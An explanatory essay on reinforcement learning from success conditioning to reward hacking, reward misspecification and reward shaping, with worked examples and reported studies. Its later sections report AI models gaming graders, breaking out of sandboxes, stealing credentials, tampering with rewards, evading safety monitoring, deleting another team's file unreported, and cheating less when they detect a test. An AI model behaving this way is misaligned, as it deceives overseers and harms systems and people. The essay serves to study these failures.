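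In a hypothetical example, half of a server's faults are simple and the rest are hard. A restart repairs every simple fault and no hard one, while a full diagnosis repairs 80% of either kind. The technicians in the recordings cannot tell the faults apart and choose between the two methods by coin toss, so they succeed 65% of the time. Nine out of 13 successes involve a simple fault. Merely asking the model for success raises its estimate that the present fault is simple from 50% to 69%. If the model then picks a restart, the estimate rises to 100%, because every successful restart in the recordings repaired a simple fault.

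The model's choices do improve a little. It restarts the server in 5 cases out of 13 instead of half, and its success rate rises to 68.5%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that copying the actions from successful episodes never does worse than the policy that produced them. For a single decision, the relative gain is exactly

variance of the actions' success rates / (average success rate)²

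The technicians' two methods succeed 50% and 80% of the time, so the gain is 0.15²/0.65², or 5.3% of 65%.

The guarantee holds only if the recorded actions depended solely on what the learner can also see, so it does not cover an engineer who had read the log. "Success" must also mean what the designers want. A target of 10 euros does not meet this condition, because the player would rather have a high average. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the learner will never do worse. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) shows that this kind of conditioning does not, in general, maximise performance.

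### The three-card game

A predictor asked for success can choose badly even when no fact about the task is hidden. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, so it is the best strategy. Opening with hearts wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses.

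Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. After opening with diamonds, such a player needs two more in a row and wins only a quarter of the time. The model's probability of opening with diamonds, given success, is therefore

P(diamonds | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model opens with diamonds less often than the random players, who do so half the time. Yet when it does open with diamonds, it always wins, because every winning game that began that way continued with diamonds. Its opening move doesn't take this into account, because the 1/4 in the formula describes what random players would do next, but the model itself will make the next move.

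Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its action as if a less competent player would make the later ones. As in self-delusion, there is a confounder, in this case the policy of whoever is playing. In the data, an opening diamond mostly indicates a random player who is about to lose. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, distinguish the action that leads to success if the old policy makes the later choices from the action that leads to success if the new policy makes them. A conditioned predictor picks the first, though an agent needs the second. A coding model with this fault might patch a symptom rather than attempt a redesign that works only if all the later edits are right.

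Suppose the model now plays a set of games and we retrain it only on the ones it wins. It opens with diamonds in a third of the games and wins all of those. It opens with hearts in the other two-thirds and wins half of those, which is also a third of all games. Half of its wins therefore begin with diamonds, so after retraining it will open with diamonds in half of its games.

| Player | Opens with diamonds | Wins |
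|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for success | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Each retraining doubles the odds of diamonds, because diamonds now win every time and hearts half the time. After ten retrainings, the model would open with diamonds 99.8% of the time.

### The theorem and its tests

Douglas and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to an optimal policy. They assume a fixed starting state, finitely many steps, states and actions, and a success-or-failure reward that depends only on the last state and action. The initial policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state. They also treat each retraining as exact, as if the model had unlimited games and fitted them perfectly.

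For a single decision, k rounds of conditioning on success give

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(success | a)ᵏ

so the share of any inferior action shrinks towards zero. In a longer task, the final choice settles first. The choice before it then faces a fixed future and settles in the same way, and so on back to the opening move.

P(success | a)^k can also be written as exp(k × log P(success | a)). Reweighting the pre-trained model by this factor gives the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with log P(success) as the reward and β = 1/k. When this objective is applied to whole card games, β values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give the same opening probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Retraining a model on its own successes is therefore equivalent to lowering β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. Karwowski and Douglas proved this equivalence for tasks of many steps in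 deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, they proved that the return never falls from one round to the next, but retraining is no longer equivalent to lowering β. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) cites counterexamples in which online versions of such conditioning diverge in stochastic environments, so the guarantee about returns may not extend to other kinds of target.

To test the idea on trained models, Douglas and colleagues trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They then prompted it to win against an opponent that moved at random, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the games it played. They repeated this once. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round of fine-tuning and 0.83 after the second. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68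 after the first round and stayed there after the second, even though it had moved first in every game used for fine-tuning.

The improvement is consistent with the theory but does not show that reduced incoherence caused it. A list of all possible games contains each game once, whereas some games occur more often than others against a random opponent, so the model may also have learned how this opponent plays. The researchers measured incoherence as the divergence between the model's ordinary play and its play when asked to win. For the first player, this divergence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. The theorem guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit, so results from two rounds neither confirm nor refute it.

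Karwowski and Douglas refined the measure of incoherence and calculated it exactly for 140 small random decision problems. Over four rounds, return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98. The relationship is much clearer here, but the calculations involved no trained model.

### Reinforcement learning as imitation of one's own successes

Russo proved that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the direction that most quickly lowers the behaviour cloning loss on a policy's own successful episodes also most quickly raises its success rate. The two updates can differ only in step size. REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm behind the training step described above, is therefore behaviour cloning of the model's own successes, with fresh episodes after every update.

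Many language-model pipelines use a coarser version, in which they sample a batch of responses, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them for many steps. Russo argues that this can be worthwhile because generating and grading responses often takes far more resources than further updates on the same data. But the policy can improve slowly. If two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a policy that chooses between them by coin toss and then copies its successes closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy in one round. By the formula for π_k, it would need 110 rounds to pull the better arm 90% of the time.

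Reinforcement learning differs from imitation mainly in that the learner produces the actions itself and something outside the learner records how they turn out. The two methods' loss functions differ less.

### What feedback explains and what the reward adds

The five-armed bandit separates the effect of feedback on the learner's own actions from the effect of reward. Counterfactual teaching, like on-policy distillation, provides only the feedback, and the learner eventually matches the careless expert. A learner that maximises reward goes on to pull the best arm every time, because reward gives it a target that the expert's behaviour does not.

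Feedback on the model's own actions can therefore explain gains that come from dropping false inferences, recovering from its own mistakes and planning around what it will be able to do later. A simple reward is enough to provide this feedback, such as one bit per game in the card game or whether the padlock opens. The reward has to explain any preference for one workable behaviour over another, such as asking for the log when the engineers in the recordings never needed to.

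*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring separately what a model learns from the results of its own actions and what it learns from reward. The researchers tried alternative actions at each point in the expert recordings and trained the model to predict the results, with no reward, before fine-tuning it on the expert's actions. On ALFWorld's household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 80.5% of the time after imitation alone and 85.9% with the added prediction training. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 93.8% and 97.7%. The gain from prediction training shrank from 5.4 to 3.9 percentage points. This may be because reinforcement learning supplies some of the same feedback, although the scores were also nearing 100%. The separation is incomplete because the alternative actions in ALFWorld were drawn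 at random from the list of permitted actions rather than from the model's own policy.

In the card game, a model learned from random players who won 3/8 of their games. Because the examples recorded who won, the model won 2/3 of its games when the user asked for success, before any practice of its own. The usual case for reinforcement learning, as stated in *Learning to Play* (2026), is therefore too strong in one respect. It holds that a teacher limits what a pupil can learn from examples, while a learner that explores has no such limit. The model did still need practice to reach perfect play.

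The claim is also too strong in the other direction. Under the formula for π*, a response that has zero probability in the pre-trained model still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward. In practice, training is also unlikely to reinforce very rare responses, because the optimiser can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose the card game had 20 rounds, and only 20 diamonds in a row guaranteed a win. Random players would produce that sequence about once in a million games. A sample of 10,000 games would have a 1% chance of containing it, and without it, a model retrained on the wins would learn never to open with diamonds. A small reward for each diamond could lead the model to the winning sequence, but whoever set the reward would already have to know that diamonds were the right suit.

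## What happens when the engineered reward is wrong

Suppose the designers of the 20-round card game guess the wrong suit. They give a reward of 1 for a win and 0.1 for each heart played, and opening with hearts still wins half the time. A model that always plays hearts then averages 2.5, with 0.5 from wins and 2 from hearts. A model that always plays diamonds wins every game and scores 1. Training on this reward moves the model towards hearts, so it ends up winning half its games instead of all of them.

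This reward is misspecified, because it differs from what the designers wanted, which was to win. Earning 2.5 by playing hearts is reward hacking.

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the proxy, which is the reward used in training, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. J₁(π) is the total that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) is its expected total under the true reward. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

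J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the training score but makes the outcome worse. In the card game, π plays only diamonds and π′ plays only hearts. The proxy gives π a score of 1 and π′ a score of 2.5, but π wins 100% of its games and π′ wins 50%. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, which means that no switch within the set can raise the training score while lowering the true score.

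Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its designers simplify the reward, either by leaving rooms out or by valuing all rooms equally:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
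| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen (worth 3) |

The last two rows differ only in the value of the kitchen, so a designer could easily cross the line without noticing.

The two safe rows are safe only because this robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room. If it could, the proxy in the first row could give a worse robot a higher score than a better one. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 under that proxy and has a true value of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but has a true value of 1.

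Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly always so. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (expected discounted visits to state s with action a)

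Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions are the same, a policy that acts partly at random can change its visits slightly in a way that raises the total for one reward and lowers the total for the other.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current step. Its most important assumption is that any policy is possible. For a finite set of policies, some nontrivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist, but looking only at policies that score well on the proxy does not help. Under the definition, one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than specifications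 to optimise, but concede that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a corrected reward, and proves that the corrected reward is unhackable relative to them. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability over a larger set of policies, but it covers the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to use the trained policy.

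### How far a KL penalty protects

Trainers usually restrict the policies that training can reach by adding a KL penalty. Suppose a pre-trained coding assistant does the task properly 90% of the time and exploits the grader 10% of the time. The grader gives proper attempts 0.5 on average, because some of them fail, and gives the exploit 1. The designers agree with the 0.5 but consider the exploit worthless. By the formula for the penalised optimum, the odds of an exploit after training are

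(0.1 / 0.9) × exp((1 − 0.5) / β)

| β | Exploits the grader | Average training reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 57.5% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A high β keeps the exploit rare, but it restrains useful changes just as much, because the penalty does not depend on whether a change is an improvement. At β = 1, the technical support assistant still guessed most of the time instead of asking for the server log.

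In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern with learned rewards. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against those models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the model it was optimised against kept rising, while its score from the original model rose at first and then fell.

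The penalty protects better against an exploit when the pre-trained model would almost never try it. If the starting probability is one in a million, training with β = 0.1 raises it only to about 0.015%, and β has to fall below 0.04 before the exploit becomes more likely than not.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that keeping an agent close to a predictive model of a trusted person may not stop it from exploiting a wrong reward. In a situation unlike anything in the model's data, what the person would do is uncertain, so the model has to assign some probability to many simple courses of action, including some the person might never take. A capable agent can look for such situations, or create them, and then follow whichever simple course earns a high reward.

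Suppose the model gives one such course a probability of one in a million. An agent that follows it with certainty has a KL divergence from the model of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, however long the course lasts. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38 units of reward, which an agent that gains 0.01 per step makes up in 138 steps. If the penalty were measured against the person instead of the model, it would be infinite, because the person would never follow this course.

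Self-delusion keeps the penalty from growing with the number of steps. The predictive model treats the agent's first few actions as evidence of how the trusted person behaves, so it assigns high probability to similar actions, and these add almost nothing to the penalty.

Cohen and his co-authors propose comparing the agent with a more cautious imitator, like the one from 2021 that asks the expert when its models disagree. The agent then receives an infinite penalty for any action that even one plausible model of the expert rules out. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they say the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

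One objection is that language-model training often gives a single reward between 0 and 1 for a whole response, so an exploit could gain at most 1, which is less than its penalty of 1.38. The argument applies better to agents that collect reward over thousands of steps, or to training with a very small β. The theory also leaves out that designers can repair the reward, though only for exploits they notice.

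### From a racing boat to a tomato garden

In the best-known early case of reward hacking, recounted by Skalse and colleagues, a boat that OpenAI trained to play a racing game in 2016 spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote flawed rewards for several environments, and training on them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, so a reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. In some cases, the true reward rose along with the flawed one before suddenly collapsing.

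Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, redrew a set of small grid worlds from 2017 as text so that language models could play them. Each specification world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the grid, named the agent's symbol and listed the possible moves, but did not state a goal. Four models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world.

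In one world the agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 in both. GPT-5-mini therefore ranks first by observed reward but second by hidden reward, which matches the formal definition.

A text version of the boat race gave a less clear result. GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one rewarding square and back off it, even after noting that it was going back and forth. This looks like the 2016 boat's behaviour, but GPT-5-mini earned only 9.43 in observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07. The reward favoured laps here, so looping was a poor way to maximise it.

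Some of the failures may also occur because the models weren't told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They stress that it still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48.42 without that instruction. But the instruction closed just over half the gap between the two models.

Good scores could also mislead. Another world tests whether an agent avoids a square that can shut it down, and agents score well by not avoiding it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the square for an item to collect and walked into it.

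Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They explain that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and training then locked in that routine before the models had tried the safe alternative. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and more precise credit for individual actions did not solve the problem. Exploration could fully solve it only where the observed reward also favours the safe route. In the tomato world, the highest possible observed reward is about 55 and the highest possible hidden reward is about 15, so an agent that explored thoroughly would have even more reason to use the trick.

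### Training a model on tasks where it can cheat

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that used real training tasks instead of small grid worlds designed to go wrong. The company took 80 of its own RL environments where a model had cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found a way to cheat. It then trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on them to see what would happen without its usual checks.

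The model learned to cheat on the training tasks, and its behaviour elsewhere changed too. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one test, it attacked a system it had described as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

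All of this happened where the model could gain a score. In tests with no clear grader, or where misbehaving would not have earned a high reward, the model seemed aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current episode. These results are reassuring about its aims, but they also mean that ordinary behavioural tests could easily miss the problem.

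Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. The earlier version never made an unauthorised attack, and none of the public models misbehaved to the same degree as the trained model. The earlier version had missed both a large amount of reinforcement learning and the chance to cheat, so comparing against it alone could not show which made the difference. The public models help separate the two because they had been through extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had tried to make hard to cheat on.

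The experiment still exaggerates the usual conditions, because every environment in it was hackable. Another language model simulated the results of all the model's actions, so the attacks reached no real system. The model might behave differently if its attacks could reach one.

Anthropic found evidence that adding alignment training environments can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward seeking, but did not give the size of the reduction in its announcement. The company had also frozen its production environments for about a month that spring to repair them.

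It is less clear whether flawed rewards caused Anthropic's security incidents. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models reached real outside systems through a misconfigured connection. The model in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, kept saying that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic later searched its training data and production models for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. Some training transcripts contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Anthropic had already said in August that it did not consider cheating in training the only cause of the incidents.

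Alignment training seems to help here too. Models with more of it did better in a separate test of biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

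A model that does what its grader rewards and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More training tasks separate the two only if the grader is wrong on some of them, and then training favours the model that does what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

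Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers put the beliefs into documents rather than the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt, or take it for a test and respond accordingly.

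They applied this to an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The difference between the rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents also changed behaviour in other ways. Both sets made the early checkpoint much more honest, which Højmark and colleagues suspect came simply from reading so much about honesty and promises. After reading that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

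A late checkpoint might simply absorb documents more thoroughly than an early one. To check this, the researchers used harmless coding habits, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact list expression, and varied which authority the documents said preferred each habit. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over another authority grew during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, the model's tendency to side with one over the other changed little or not at all. This makes it more likely that the training increased the grader's influence in particular, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

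The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat. Changing the documents shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to hack its rewards. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that cheating on some tasks makes a model more responsive to graders elsewhere.

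The o3 result does not seem to hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so it is weak evidence about o3. But it does show that reinforcement learning with a checker does not always make a model follow its grader.

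### Why similar training gives different results

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reward hacking can be hard to produce on purpose. The research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program that passed the faulty one is correct. The easiest exploit is to insert a certain string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code can change the inputs that the checker uses to compute the expected answers.

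The group trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the faulty checkers and tried many variations. The models learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstated the hacking, because many of the programs behind it were genuine attempts whose bugs the faulty checker had missed.

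EleutherAI then switched to imitation, fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on the other 13. After this training, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to cheat, each finding about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

A low starting probability of hacking would explain the slow learning, since training seldom reinforces what a model almost never tries. Asking for exploits in the prompt raises that probability and makes hacking easier to train. The result therefore suggests that the same faulty checker can be harmless with one model and harmful with another, and that demonstrations of cheating can prepare a model to exploit it.

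*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when a rare way of reasoning becomes dominant. It starts from the idea that a habit of thought becomes more common in training if it tends to come with high reward. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. One plausible reason is that a trick suited to one kind of task out of 100 is reinforced in only a hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. If so, developers who add more kinds of task to improve general ability could also be encouraging reward-seeking. The evidence comes from a toy model, so the claim about real training remains a hypothesis.

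Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. If developers can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, they can change that pressure instead of training against each symptom.

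### How often current models cheat

Tests in mid-2026 found cheating in every model they covered. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

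In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), gives the rates for five models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%.

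The newest models from the same two companies do much better on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds results for models from Anthropic and SpaceXAI:

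| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates cannot be compared with AISI's because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ. But the rates within the table vary far too much for the amount of cheating to be an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, although the table does not show which measures work. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to changes ranging from its pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than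 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can also get a low cheating rate by recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

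Across a set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models had the same rate on Gray Swan's test. peralice, who describes these results as very tentative, also tried Fable 5.2 on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark, with no planted temptation. The model exploited real flaws in the task's grader.

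## What it costs to choose a reward or to collect demonstrations

Designers usually design a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. If they find a flaw, they revise the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

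### Four numbers and an hour

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, spend an hour on a simple design problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

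The participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other incentives, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task in every layout of the grid. One of them chose these values:

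| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks sensible by itself, but together they make never eating the best policy when the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. An agent that waits beside the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty averages about 0.18 reward per step. One that walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back averages about −0.1, because it spends so much of the trip hungry and thirsty. Most participants (83%) chose rewards this way, rating each state by itself, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over an episode.

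A reward can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward's four numbers and ranked the versions by how much time the agents spent not hungry. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate changed the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With one reward, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm were not hungry for about 139,000 of a million training steps, while agents trained with the A2C algorithm were not hungry for about 15,000.

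By the researchers' count, 15 of 22 participants also overfitted their rewards. The count includes anyone who had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. It would also include a participant who simply picked the worse reward, so the computer experiments are stronger evidence. Those experiments suggest that a team may have to search for a reward again when it changes its algorithm.

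### Checking a reward without training on it

Some mistakes in a reward take little work to find. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend writing down two trips that everybody would rank the same way and adding up the reward for each. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Of the nine published rewards for which they could work out the totals, seven gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

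A reward function determines how often a car can crash and still earn as much as one that stays parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −5. A car that completes one trip for every two crashes then breaks even with a parked one, although it crashes once every 10 km. Raising the break-even point to a million kilometres per crash would take a penalty of about a million. None of the nine rewards had a break-even distance above Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the distance per crash for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine was for a racing game.

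Early in training the car crashes constantly, and a huge penalty can teach it never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error instead. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that driving research still gives too little attention to reward design.

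### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used reward shaping, which in these papers meant rewarding habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as results. Shaping gives the agent something to learn from before its first success, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away.

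The paper behind the lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives a form of shaping that avoids this:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ is a number that designers assign to each state, usually higher for states nearer the goal. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

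Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

= −Φ(s₀), if the final state has a potential of zero.

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The remainder depends only on where the episode started. Shaping therefore changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designers know more about the environment.

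The guarantee preserves mistakes as well. If the original reward favours a boat that circles for points, circling remains the best policy after shaping. Nor does the guarantee cover what happens during learning, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single gap in a line of lava, and it could see only the squares near it. They compared four rewards, with ten runs each:

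| Extra reward | Average success rate over training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 45% | 53.3% |
| Potential from the shortest safe path | 84% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for approaching, no penalty for retreating | 0% | 7.7% |

The gap between the first two success rates could easily be chance, but these potentials explain the deaths. They are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they must be zero. Halfway across, stepping into lava therefore earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying gains nothing over the whole episode, because the shaping total is the same either way, but an agent that has barely started training has not learned that.

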